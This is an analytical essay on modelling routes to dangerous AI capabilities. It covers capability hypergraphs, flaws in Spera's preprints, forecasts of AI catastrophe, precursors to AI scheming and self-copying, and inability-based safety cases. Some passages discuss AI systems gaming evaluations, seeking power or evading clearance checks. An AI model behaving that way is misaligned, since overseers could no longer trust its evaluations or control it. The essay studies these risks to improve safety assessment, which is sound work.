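Datalog, named in the title of Spera's second preprint, is a database language made of if-then rules. An arrow from a and b to c becomes "if has(a) and has(b), then has(c)". Spera proves that this translation works in both directions and preserves closures, safe profiles and minimal unsafe sets. The translation uses only the simplest form of Datalog, in which rules have no variables. Spera acknowledges that the resemblance between such arrows and if-then rules was already well known. He wants to borrow methods from database research, for example to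 update the results after a developer adds a tool without recomputing everything.

Spera also argues in the preprint that the framework can express only monotone rules, and so cannot express parity, where the answer is "yes" if a profile contains an even number of the listed capabilities. The conclusion is right, but the example in the proof doesn't support it. The example compares a profile of one capability with a profile of two, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes", as a monotone rule allows. Going from zero capabilities to one does break monotonicity, because the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

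He adds that the same argument excludes "threshold queries with a non-trivial lower bound". This is wrong if he means "at least k of n". A system that has at least three of five prerequisites still has at least three after gaining another, so the rule is monotone, and ten ordinary Datalog rules express it. Ordinary Datalog cannot express rules with an upper limit, such as "exactly three of five" or "at most three of five", because they hold for a system with three prerequisites and fail once it gains a fourth.

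No set of arrows can represent one capability interfering with another, either. Suppose an agent can reach a target through an open network connection, and installing a monitoring tool closes the connection. Gaining the tool then makes the target unreachable. The modeller can list "open connection" as a capability and remove it from the profile when the developer installs the tool. This works for one system, but if a second system without the tool joins the first, their combined profile includes an open connection again. That is correct only if the second system would really send and receive data for the first, which the modeller has to decide separately.

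### Does each new capability add less than the one before?

One version of the hypergraph preprint includes a theorem of diminishing returns, under which the gain from a new capability never increases when the system acquires other capabilities first. The gain is the number of capabilities that become reachable because of the new one, counting the new one itself.

The three-capability network is a counterexample. Adding u₂ to an empty profile makes only u₂ reachable, a gain of 1. Adding u₂ to a profile that already contains u₁ makes both u₂ and f reachable, a gain of 2. Spera's proof relies on the claim that the size of the closure shows diminishing returns in any system with the three properties of a closure, and this network has all three.

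The dependency structure determines the pattern of gains. Suppose a target has five prerequisites and a system acquires them one by one:

| Rule for the target | Gains from the first to the fifth prerequisite |
|---|---|
| Any one | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| At least three | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| All five | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |

The theorem is true if every arrow has a single prerequisite. Each capability then unlocks a fixed set of others, and having other capabilities first can only mean that some of that set is already reachable.

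The error matters because Spera derives a practical method from the theorem. An assessor who can study only a few additions would repeatedly pick the one that adds the most to those already chosen. With diminishing returns, this method would always achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Without them it can do far worse. Suppose a unlocks one further capability, b unlocks another, and u₁ and u₂ together unlock a hundred. Counting the addition itself, a and b each add 2, while u₁ and u₂ each add only 1 alone. An assessor choosing two additions by this method would pick a and b, for a total of 4, when u₁ and u₂ would give 102. Ranking capabilities by what each would add alone will tend to miss the ones that are dangerous in combination.

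### Checking, listing and finding dangerous combinations

Both preprints classify an easy task as hard. Spera states that deciding whether a given set B is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean, on a standard assumption in computer science, that no method is fast in every case. But the reachability procedure provides a fast method. B is a minimal unsafe set if the procedure reaches something forbidden from B, but reaches nothing forbidden after any single member is removed. Checking a set of ten capabilities therefore takes eleven runs. There is no need to try removing two or more members at once, because an unsafe set stays unsafe when capabilities are added back.

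The original proof builds on a problem about hitting sets, which contain at least one member of every group in a given collection. Deciding whether a given hitting set has any superfluous members also takes only one check per member, although Spera treats this problem as hard.

Finding the smallest unsafe set is hard because it can require solving the smallest hitting set problem. Suppose a target requires many intermediate skills, and any one of several tools can supply each skill. Leaving aside the target itself, a smallest unsafe set is then a smallest selection of tools that supplies every skill. Finding that selection is the smallest hitting set problem, which Karp included in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems. An assessor can therefore quickly confirm that a suspected combination is dangerous and has no superfluous member, but may be unable to establish that no smaller dangerous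 combination exists.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can be impractical because the list can be so long. For the threshold "at least 10 of 20", any program would have to print 184,756 sets. Spera writes that a program can produce the list in time that grows moderately with the list's length, though the same preprint elsewhere describes the underlying problem as open.

This weakens Spera's proposal for supervising groups of systems. An assessor would compile the list once and then, whenever systems began to work together, check whether their combined profile contained any set on it. The check is correct, but a single run of the reachability procedure on the combined profile gives the same answer, and with the 210 arrows in the table above it takes only a few hundred steps. Compiling the list is worthwhile only if the list is short or the assessor wants to see the dangerous combinations for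 some other reason.

### Watching only the next step

Spera also proposes that assessors watch the "near-miss frontier", the capabilities that are each the only missing prerequisite of some arrow and whose addition would leave the profile safe. A lemma in the hypergraph preprint states that every safe addition to a profile comes from this frontier. If that were so, an assessor could follow a system's growth by watching a short list.

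The lemma also fails on the three-capability network. A system that starts with no capabilities is missing both prerequisites of the only arrow, so the frontier is empty, but the system can still safely acquire u₁. The proof assumes that the closure grows only when the new capability supplies the last missing prerequisite of some arrow. Here the closure grows only because it now includes u₁.

An assessor who wants warning of a forbidden capability would look for arrows to it that lack one prerequisite, but this method has the same limitation. After the system acquires u₁, the arrow to f lacks only u₂, so an assessor who updates the list after every change gets a warning. The assessor gets no warning if the system acquires both capabilities at once, as it might through a software update or when a second system joins. This can happen more easily under a threshold rule. A system with one of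 the five prerequisites in an "at least three" rule is two short and triggers no warning, yet it reaches the target as soon as it joins a system that has two others.

The natural remedy is to find how many additions separate a system from the target. In a model of 1,000 capabilities, trying every pair of additions takes up to 499,500 runs of the procedure, which a computer can manage. Trying every set of three takes up to about 166 million. The search soon becomes impractical as the number of additions grows, for the same reason that finding the smallest unsafe set is hard.

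### Routes made of people and components

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) use a similar network to analyse control over high-risk automated actions, such as releasing a payment. They work at Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a Chinese company, and label their August preprint as not peer-reviewed. The prerequisites in their model are powers, such as issuing a command, accepting it or replacing a device's firmware. Each power belongs to one or more "trust domains" (parties or groups of components under common control). They ask which sets of domains can make the action happen.

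Their notation covers all three structures. An ordinary arrow requires all its prerequisites, several arrows to the same result express alternatives, and a threshold arrow carries a number k and fires when k of its prerequisites are present. They also keep the model monotone with safeguards. If a device can refuse a command, they model its acceptance as one more prerequisite, controlled by a particular party, rather than its refusal as something that switches the action off.

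One of their examples is an appliance that produces digital signatures. In normal operation, one party sends the command, and a second party's device accepts it and signs. A third party can install maintenance firmware and sign without the normal check. Producing a signature therefore requires either the first two parties together or the third alone. An analyst who treated the normal procedure as the full list of requirements would wrongly conclude that nobody could produce a signature alone.

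Another example shows that a threshold may be weaker than it looks. A company releases a payment only after two of three people approve it. If one department can reset all three people's login details, it can supply both approvals itself, so that part of the process needs only one party. If the approvers control their own logins and a separate department releases the money, releasing a payment takes two approvers and that department. The rule is "at least two of three" in both cases, but Wu and colleagues count the parties who control the approvals rather than the approvals themselves.

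All but one of the cases are invented to test the method. The exception concerns Havenlon's own protocol, where Wu and colleagues find that the ordinary procedure requires five domains, while a route through certificate replacement requires three. They note that the results hold only for the powers an analyst has listed, so a forgotten debugging interface could add a route.

### Knowledge spaces

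A similar distinction appeared much earlier in educational psychology. In the 1980s Doignon and Falmagne founded knowledge space theory, which describes what a student may know by listing the possible "knowledge states", each a set of problems the student can solve. Researchers use it to design tests and to question teachers about prerequisites.

The simplest version of the theory puts the problems in a prerequisite order, with a single list of earlier problems that a student must master before each one, so it can express only conjunctive rules. The richer version gives each problem one or more alternative lists, and a student who can solve the problem must have mastered everything on at least one of them. Expressing "at least k of n" takes C(n, k) lists, as it does in a hypergraph without counting nodes.

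These lists give the prerequisites that are necessary for solving a problem, but a student may have mastered every one and still not have learned to solve it. In a capability hypergraph, the prerequisites of an arrow are sufficient, so the result follows as soon as they are present. We therefore can't use the theory behind the lists to infer what two students could solve together, but it can show that a skill must have more than one list of prerequisites.

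In both versions, the union of two possible states is also possible, because every problem in it keeps the prerequisites that supported it before. With a prerequisite order, the overlap of two possible states is possible too. If both states contain a problem, both contain its only list of prerequisites, so their overlap does as well. Conversely, a theorem that goes back to Birkhoff shows that, for finite sets, any collection of states that contains the empty state, the full state, and all its unions and overlaps comes from a prerequisite order. Doignon and Falmagne proved the corresponding result for alternative lists, where the collection need not contain its overlaps.

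In the project example, T requires either {P, C, R} or {P, H}, so {P, C, R, T} and {P, H, T} are both possible states. Their overlap, {P, T}, isn't possible because planning alone doesn't support T. No model with a single list of prerequisites for T can allow both states and exclude their overlap.

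## When does a conjunctive-only model understate the routes, and when does it overstate them?

The target T, "completes a long technical project unsupervised", has three routes: planning, coding and research {P, C, R}; planning and recruiting human help {P, H}; and planning, specialist software and research {P, S, R}. A single list of required capabilities can't represent all three routes, so any such list misjudges some systems. The choice of capabilities determines whether T looks harder or easier to reach than it is.

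### Three ways to write a single list

T is reachable from 11 of the 32 possible profiles. None of the 16 profiles without planning reaches it. All eight profiles with both planning and recruiting reach it. Of the eight with planning but not recruiting, only the three that combine research with coding, specialist software, or both reach it.

A modeller might list only the route they know, say {P, C, R}, because they have seen people complete projects that way. They might ask several experts what a project needs and require everything anyone mentions. Or they might list only what all the routes share, which here is planning. An assessor then flags a system as able to reach T if its profile contains everything on the list.

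| Rule the assessor uses | Profiles flagged | Able profiles missed | False alarms | Probability at p = 0.3 | Probability at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.763 |
| Known route: P, C, R | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.512 |
| Everything mentioned: P, C, R, H, S | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.328 |
| Shared core: P | 16 | 0 | 5 | 0.300 | 0.800 |

The probabilities are based on the assumption that a system has each capability with probability p, independently of the others. To reach T, it needs planning and either recruiting, or research with at least one of coding and software. At p = 0.8, the probability that it meets these requirements is 0.8 × [0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.96] = 0.763.

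Which list comes closest depends on how common the capabilities are. At p = 0.8, the shared core is off by 4 percentage points and the known route by 25. At p = 0.3, the core is off by 18 points because most systems that can plan can't do much else, and the known route is off by only 10 because few systems have any route.

Requiring every capability is the least cautious of the three choices in a safety assessment, even though it can feel cautious. Suppose two experts are both correct, one in saying that P and H are enough and the other in saying that P, C and R are enough. An assessor flags 8 profiles using the first expert's list and 4 using the second's. If the modeller merges the lists and requires P, C, R and H, the assessor flags only 2. Flagging any system that satisfies either list catches 10 of the 11 able profiles.

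The direction of the error follows from two checks, which work for any monotone target:

- If the list contains a whole route, there are no false alarms, because every flagged system has that route. If it doesn't, a system with exactly the listed capabilities is a false alarm.
- If everything on the list belongs to the shared core, the assessor misses no able system, because every route includes the core. If the list contains anything else, some route does without that item, and the assessor misses a system that has only that route.

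A list can fail both checks. An assessor who uses "P and C" flags 8 profiles, 2 of which cannot reach T, and misses 5 that can. A list passes both checks only if it contains a whole route and nothing outside the core, which is possible only when the target has just one route.

A conjunctive-only model is less accurate for threshold targets. Under "at least three of five", 16 of the 32 profiles reach the target, but a list of one route's prerequisites flags only 4. No prerequisite is common to every route, so a list of the shared core is empty and flags all 32. Under "at least 10 of 20", about 59% of profiles reach the target, but a list of one route's prerequisites flags only about one profile in a thousand.

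### Arrival dates

The same mistakes also shift forecasts of when T arrives. Suppose planning (P) arrives in year 2, research (R) in year 3, recruiting (H) in year 4, coding (C) in year 5 and specialist software (S) in year 6. The route {P, H} is then complete in year 4, {P, C, R} in year 5 and {P, S, R} in year 6, so T arrives in year 4, when the first route is complete.

A forecaster who lists the known route expects T in year 5, and one who requires everything expects it in year 6. Both would believe the system safe for a year or more after it could complete the project. A forecaster who lists only the core expects T in year 2 and prepares two years early. The known-route forecast would have been right if the known route had been {P, H}, but knowing how people usually complete such projects doesn't show which route an AI system will complete first.

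These dates are certain, and real ones are not. Suppose recruiting is equally likely to arrive in year 2, 4 or 6, and coding in year 3, 5 or 7, independently of each other. Their average dates are still years 4 and 5. With the other dates unchanged, T arrives in the following years:

| | Coding in year 3 | Coding in year 5 | Coding in year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting in year 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
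| Recruiting in year 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Recruiting in year 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

T averages about 3.4 years, more than half a year earlier than the average for the fastest route. An early arrival on either route brings T forward, and when recruiting is late, coding may still be early. A forecaster who estimates an average date for each route and then picks the earliest will therefore tend to predict too late a date, even if the list includes every route.

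Inside a route, uncertainty has the opposite effect, because a route is complete only when its last member arrives. If coding and research each independently had an even chance of arriving in year 3 or year 7, each would arrive in year 5 on average, but the later of the two would arrive in year 6 on average. Uncertain dates therefore bring forward targets with many short routes and can delay targets with a few long ones. The effect on T also depends on whether the dates are independent. If recruiting and coding are always both early, both middling or both late, T arrives in year 2, 4 or 6, and the average goes back to 4.

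### Bounds from partial knowledge

An assessor who doesn't know the full structure may still know one route and one necessary capability, which are more informative together than either is alone. A system that has all of {P, C, R} can reach T, and a system without planning can't. This settles 20 of the 32 profiles, 4 as able and 16 as unable. The remaining 12 have planning but lack coding, research or both, and the assessor should treat them as undetermined, although seven of them can in fact reach T. The same two facts limit the probability at p = 0.8 to between 0.512 and 0.8, and the arrival date to between year 2 and year 5.

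Each further route the assessor discovers raises the lower bound on what systems can do, while blocking sets reduce the upper bound. For example, {H, R} is a blocking set, so a system needs at least one of recruiting and research to reach T.

| What the assessor knows | Profiles flagged | Probability at p = 0.8 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower bound on ability* | | | |
| Route {P, C, R} | 4 | 0.512 | year 5 |
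| Also route {P, H} | 10 | 0.742 | year 4 |
| Also route {P, S, R} | 11 | 0.763 | year 4 |
| *Upper bound on ability* | | | |
| Blocking set {P} | 16 | 0.800 | year 2 |
| Also blocking set {H, R} | 12 | 0.768 | year 3 |
| Also blocking set {H, C, S} | 11 | 0.763 | year 4 |

The two bounds meet at the true rule. In this example, one extra piece of knowledge on each side narrows the gap between them from 29 percentage points to less than 3.

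The lower bound usually has better evidence. One successful demonstration proves that some set of capabilities is enough, and the bound stays valid even if a few of them turn out to be unnecessary. The upper bound depends on a blocking set, which is a claim about every route, including routes nobody has thought of. If a system could finish the project by trial and error, without planning, all three upper bounds in the table would be wrong. An assessor can use the known route to show that a system is dangerous, but has to rely on the upper bound to clear it as safe, because a system that can't follow the known route might still succeed by another.

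### When a single list is good enough

Counting profiles treats all 32 as equally relevant, which can make the structure look more important than it is in practice.

One case is a bottleneck that all the alternatives share. If planning arrives in year 7 instead of year 2, the true rule and all three lists give year 7, because everything else is in place by then. If only one system in ten can plan, and each of the other capabilities is present in eight out of ten, the probability of T is 0.095, compared with 0.100 for the shared core and 0.064 for the known route. The known-route list then misclassifies about 3 systems in 100 rather than 25, although it still misses a third of those that can reach T.

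Alternative routes may also share a requirement that the model omits. If coding, recruiting and using specialist software all require keeping track of a task for several weeks, a system that cannot do this has no route, however many the model lists. An assessor who finds such a requirement can safely ignore the alternatives that depend on it when judging a system that does not meet it.

Some routes in the richer model may be unusable in practice. If no one will take instructions from an AI system, and the specialist software isn't available to it, {P, C, R} is the only real route and the known-route list is exact. The richer model would then raise seven false alarms. Leaving out routes lowers the estimated probability by at most the sum of their probabilities. Dropping one route with a probability of 0.1% therefore does little harm, but dropping a hundred such routes could lower the estimate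 by as much as 10 percentage points. A route that is closed today can open later, for instance when a company starts selling the software.

A single list can be exact if its items are broad enough. "T needs planning and getting the technical work done" is a correct all-required list, because the second item covers every way of doing the work. The difficulty is then in testing that item. If the assessor tests only coding and research, the list is in effect P, C and R again.

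The most important objection concerns capabilities that rise together. Suppose that nine systems out of ten have either all five capabilities, with probability 0.8, or none of them. In the tenth, the capabilities are independent. Each capability still has probability 0.8 overall, but the correlation between any two is now 0.9.

| Rule the assessor uses | Independent capabilities | Strongly correlated capabilities |
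|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.763 | 0.796 |
| Known route | 0.512 | 0.771 |
| Everything mentioned | 0.328 | 0.753 |
| Shared core | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The known-route list is now off by 2.5 percentage points instead of 25. If new AI systems mostly improve at everything at once, an assessor using a wrong list will still judge most of them correctly.

This reassurance no longer holds when a developer removes a capability on purpose. Suppose the developer trains all these systems not to code. An assessor using the known-route list would put the probability of T at zero. The true probability is 0.794, because nearly every system that lost coding still has the other four capabilities. If the capabilities were independent, it would be 0.742. Correlation therefore makes the list slightly less accurate for the systems the developer claims to have made safe, although it makes the list more accurate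 for ordinary systems.

Capabilities can also rise together but in a fixed order. If every developer's systems acquire them in the order of the dates above, every leading system between years 4 and 5 has planning, research and recruiting but not coding. All of these systems can complete the project, but an assessor using the known-route list would clear them.

### The dispute over forecasts of AI catastrophe

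Forecasters have argued about a similar choice in modeling events, and much of the argument goes back to a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

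Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes three errors in it. People multiply the probabilities they assign to each stage today, instead of the probability of each stage given that all the earlier ones have happened. They avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the product. They also overlook alternatives, so they require stages that the outcome doesn't need.

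Overlooking alternatives is the only one of these mistakes that concerns the model's structure. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that overlooked alternatives didn't seem to play a critical role in Silver's forecast. But Arbital gives an example from the same race, in which Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

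The correlated capabilities above illustrate the mistake about conditional probabilities. Each of the five has probability 0.8, and multiplying these gives 0.328, but the true chance of having all five is 0.753. The correct calculation uses 0.98 for the chance of the second capability given the first, and higher values for each later capability given those before it. Someone who thought 0.98 was overconfident and used 0.8 again would underestimate the chance of having all five, even if their list of capabilities was correct.

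Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for events that really must all happen, so Yudkowsky went too far in recommending giving up the method altogether. He had also criticised Kaufman's estimate of his own chance of revival through cryonics, the freezing of people after death. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had seen only one significant path to revival. He put the main alternative, reviving the frozen body directly instead of scanning the brain, at under 0.1%. If he is right, leaving it out hardly affects the result. He also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many visitors will become customers, and that this works better than guessing the total.

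Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to AI. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It gives six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070, each with its probability given the ones before:

1. Building systems with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
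3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

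Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six conditions and gets about 5%. (In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.) He accepts that 5% is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six. Someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three abilities might still seek power. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. In the terms used here, he has listed one route and believes that its members are close to being the shared core. He also warns that reducing an argument to very few premises can hide real requirements.

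Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an estimate near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. Soares's own rough estimates were also lower with more steps, at 77% with three and 69% with six.

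However, the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from the probabilities they give the same conditions, and has little to do with missing routes. Carlsmith's appendix shortens his argument to three conditions: such systems become possible, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. He gives them 65%, 35% and 20%, for a total of about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, for 77%. Soares also expects some further risk from scenarios that don't fit the conditions. In replies printed alongside the comments, Carlsmith doubts that these scenarios account for much, because he thinks almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes most of his conditions.

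Carlsmith also answers that some arguments do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill is in working out how many separate requirements an argument has. He agrees that a good list should show what makes its items correlated, and says he has considered revising his fifth probability for that reason.

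Soares also suggests writing a second list, of conditions that are all required for survival. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He says these numbers aren't his own. If survival needs all three, the absence of any one is enough for catastrophe, so a conjunctive model of survival is also a disjunctive model of catastrophe.

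The two lists don't contradict each other, because each would set only a minimum for the risk. If Carlsmith's conditions are enough for catastrophe, the risk is at least the probability that they all hold. If Soares's conditions are all necessary for survival, the chance of survival is at most the probability that they all hold, which also sets a minimum for the risk. Carlsmith objects that Soares's conditions aren't really necessary, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example. If he is right, the illustration makes the same error as the "everything mentioned" list, and survival looks harder to reach than it is.

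Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives a much longer list of conditions for survival and puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) at over 90%. He concedes that the factors "aren't totally disjunctive", since a good enough technical solution could make up for poor teamwork or poor coordination. He also grants that a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Carlsmith and Soares both admit that their lists leave out alternatives and think the omission is small, but neither gives evidence that would settle its size.

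Carlsmith's dangerous system must have all three abilities named in his first condition, but one of them, "advanced capabilities", can mean beating the best humans at any of several powerful tasks, such as research, engineering or persuasion. His fifth condition also contains alternatives, since a system could get people to work for it by paying, promising, persuading or threatening. His list is therefore conjunctive only at the top level, like "planning and getting the technical work done". Soares gives strategic awareness less weight than Carlsmith does, but mainly for systems that people might use to prevent a catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that strategic awareness is crucial to the argument that a system would seek power. An ability can be necessary for one target and optional for another, so people who disagree about whether it is necessary may have different targets in mind.

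Others have made the disjunctive claim about capabilities more broadly. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that several pathways are each sufficient for disaster, so blocking one isn't enough. A book chapter by Sotala extends this argument to the ways an AI might become dangerously capable, some of them well short of superintelligence. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, that would "individually suffice" for an AI with general scientific ability to outperform humans quickly.

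A claim that each advantage is enough without the others needs as much support as a claim that something is necessary. Treating parts of a route as whole routes leads to false alarms. In the project example, a modeller who took each of the five capabilities to be enough on its own for T would flag 31 of the 32 profiles, 20 of them wrongly.

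## Where do AI threat models and safety cases rely on necessary capabilities?

Assessors of AI systems rarely write out a full rule like the one for the technical project. Instead, they list warning signs, argue that a system lacks some skill, or test the hardest step of an attack. All three practices depend on which capabilities the harm requires, and therefore on the possible routes to that harm, even if nobody has mapped them.

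### Precursory capabilities

The strictest claim of necessity concerns precursory capabilities, the early signs of a dangerous capability. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research define them as "simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible". Under this definition, the shared core is the complete set of precursory capabilities.

Pistillo and Stix's own example doesn't meet the definition. They write that a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which in turn requires precision, hand-eye coordination, and knowledge of tools and locks. But Schneier's thief could also cut the safe open or bribe someone who knew the combination, so locksmithing is needed for only one of several routes. Pistillo and Stix also say that a thief with this skill is "more effective" than one without it, which is a much weaker claim, since a skill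 can make success more likely without being necessary.

Pistillo and Stix also sketch a chart of precursors to scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Some of its links hold by definition, since a system that can achieve goals covertly can achieve goals. Others depend on what the assessor is worried about. Reasoning about oversight may be part of what scheming means, but a system might learn to game its evaluations because training rewarded it for doing so, without reasoning about its overseers. The reasoning would then be necessary for scheming but not for the harm. They call the chart illustrative and recommend that later versions show the causal links as a network.

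*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies such as ISO agree on a list that would eventually include every precursory capability. If the drafters apply the definition of a precursory capability strictly, each addition reveals more of the shared core; otherwise, the list drifts towards requiring every capability anyone mentions.

Pistillo raises several objections to his own proposal for a standard list. Researchers understand AI capabilities poorly and the capabilities change quickly, so the list could be inaccurate, incomplete and soon out of date. Experts might never agree on it, and an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. Companies might do better to define their existing thresholds more precisely. He replies that experts can begin with the parts they agree on, through an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum,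 and leave the rest for later.

This advice is useful when experts know different routes, because their agreement filters out items that belong to only one route. In the project example, an expert who knows only {P, H} and another who knows only {P, C, R} agree only on P, the shared core. The advice doesn't help if all the experts have the same route in mind.

### Alarms and clearances

How much harm a wrong item does depends on how a developer uses the list. Pistillo and Stix propose that developers tell a government AI safety institute about each precursory capability as soon as a test finds it. Pistillo also proposes that developers take protective measures at that point unless they can show that the system is safe. In both proposals, finding any single item on the list is enough to require action.

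Such an alarm catches every capable system if the list contains a blocking set, meaning at least one member of every route. A single item from the shared core is enough. Clearing a system because it lacks a listed item is much riskier, since this is reliable only if that item belongs to the shared core.

The table applies both uses to two lists for the project target, which 11 of the 32 profiles can reach.

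| List | How the assessor uses it | Profiles flagged | Able profiles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, R | Flag if any item is present | 28 | 0 | 17 |
| P, C, R | Clear if any item is absent | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| C, R | Flag if any item is present | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| C, R | Clear if any item is absent | 8 | 7 | 4 |

The same three items catch every able system when used as an alarm but miss most of them when used as a clearance. The alarm also produces 17 false alarms out of 28. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a report or a further test, but it would be hard to defend if an alarm stopped development. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) gives early warning as the first advantage of such lists, and that is the use in which their mistakes matter least.

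### Company safety policies

Several AI companies had lists of precursor capabilities by late 2024. Pistillo and Stix collected the ones for autonomy, roughly the ability to keep operating without human help. Anthropic listed eight precursors, OpenAI seven and Google DeepMind two. All three companies included acquiring resources and some form of self-copying. Only Anthropic listed deceiving people, and only OpenAI listed self-improvement.

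Together the lists contain about a dozen different skills. Either some of these skills aren't necessary, or each company left out some that are. The companies didn't claim that every skill was necessary. Anthropic called its items "simpler precursors", and Pistillo and Stix note that the companies' thresholds are levels of capability that need not be causally related. Merging the lists and requiring every item would be the "everything mentioned" mistake.

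Companies often word their thresholds in terms of results. OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Critics object that reasonable observers could disagree about what this means, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still describes company thresholds as largely qualitative. But such vague wording has the advantage of covering every route to the result, because it doesn't specify how the model helps.

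The routes also matter when a developer has to show that a model hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a report attesting that a model was "sufficiently far from each of the relevant Capability Thresholds". Evaluators have to support such a statement with tests of particular tasks, so their evidence covers only the routes that someone thought to test. Pistillo argues that company policies already depend on an unstated claim that the systems can't do what the thresholds describe.

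### Inability claims

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and traces the method to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case can rest on inability, meaning that the system lacks something the harm would require. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case that divides the claim into red lines and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them. The paper warns that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems. Researchers have made similar inability arguments about scheming.

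An inability claim is sound if the system lacks every member of at least one blocking set. The developer can choose whichever set is easiest to test, but must know the routes to recognise a blocking set. Suppose a developer argues that a system can't complete the technical project because it can neither recruit people nor do research. If the developer is 95% sure of each absence, independently, it can be about 90% sure of both. It must also be sure that every route requires recruiting or research. If it is 80% sure of that, its confidence in the whole argument is about 72%. More tests of recruiting and research could raise the 90%, but couldn't lift the total above 80%. The system could still be safe if the argument fails, since it might be unable to follow the route the developer overlooked.

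*Safety case template for frontier AI* makes an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support this claim, the developer has to show that the system enables none of the listed conventional attacks and that novel attacks are under control. Side claims state that each list is complete.

The template's worked example concerns an attacker with technical skills but no security expertise. Evaluators test whether the AI system can help find software weaknesses and whether it can help exploit them. The example describes the threat first as "discovery and exploitation" and later as "discovering or exploiting", which set different conditions for safety. If the attacker needs help with both tasks, the system is safe if it fails at least one test. If help with either task is enough, because the attacker can manage the other by different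 means, the system is safe only if it fails both.

Developers must test at least the "easiest" threats, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, on the reasoning that a system unable to enable these is unlikely to enable anything worse. This works when harder attacks need the same skills at a higher level, just as someone who can't run ten kilometres can't run a marathon. It doesn't follow when capabilities are yes-or-no. No route contains another, so every harder route omits at least one capability that the easiest route needs, and that may be the one the system lacks. For example, the shortest route to the project is {P, H}, but a system that can't recruit people (H) may still have {P, C, R}.

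There is a little evidence on whether an AI model that fails easy tests will also fail harder ones. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports how an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did on 50 security puzzles graded by difficulty. The model solved both of the trivial puzzles, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate fell as difficulty rose, but it solved a hard puzzle despite failing half of the easy ones. A single puzzle is thin evidence, though it does show that failing an easy test doesn't guarantee failing every hard one.

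For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release rather than on inability. Nobody can list these attacks in advance, so the developer watches for them and commits to revising the safety case or taking the system offline. The two categories, conventional and novel, cover every attack by definition, but protection against an unforeseen attack depends on how quickly the developer responds. The template acknowledges that harm could occur before anyone notices, especially if people can download the model, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

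The list of conventional attacks may also have gaps, since governments keep some methods secret. The template suggests working with national authorities to fill them. It describes uncertainty about completeness, including whether developers have found all the relevant threats, as "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. Even a complete list can become incomplete if a new tool opens another route long after the tests. Inability claims therefore need continued attention, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* emphasises that a safety case covers a system's whole life, from early development until it is taken out of service.

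### Many techniques, few blocking sets

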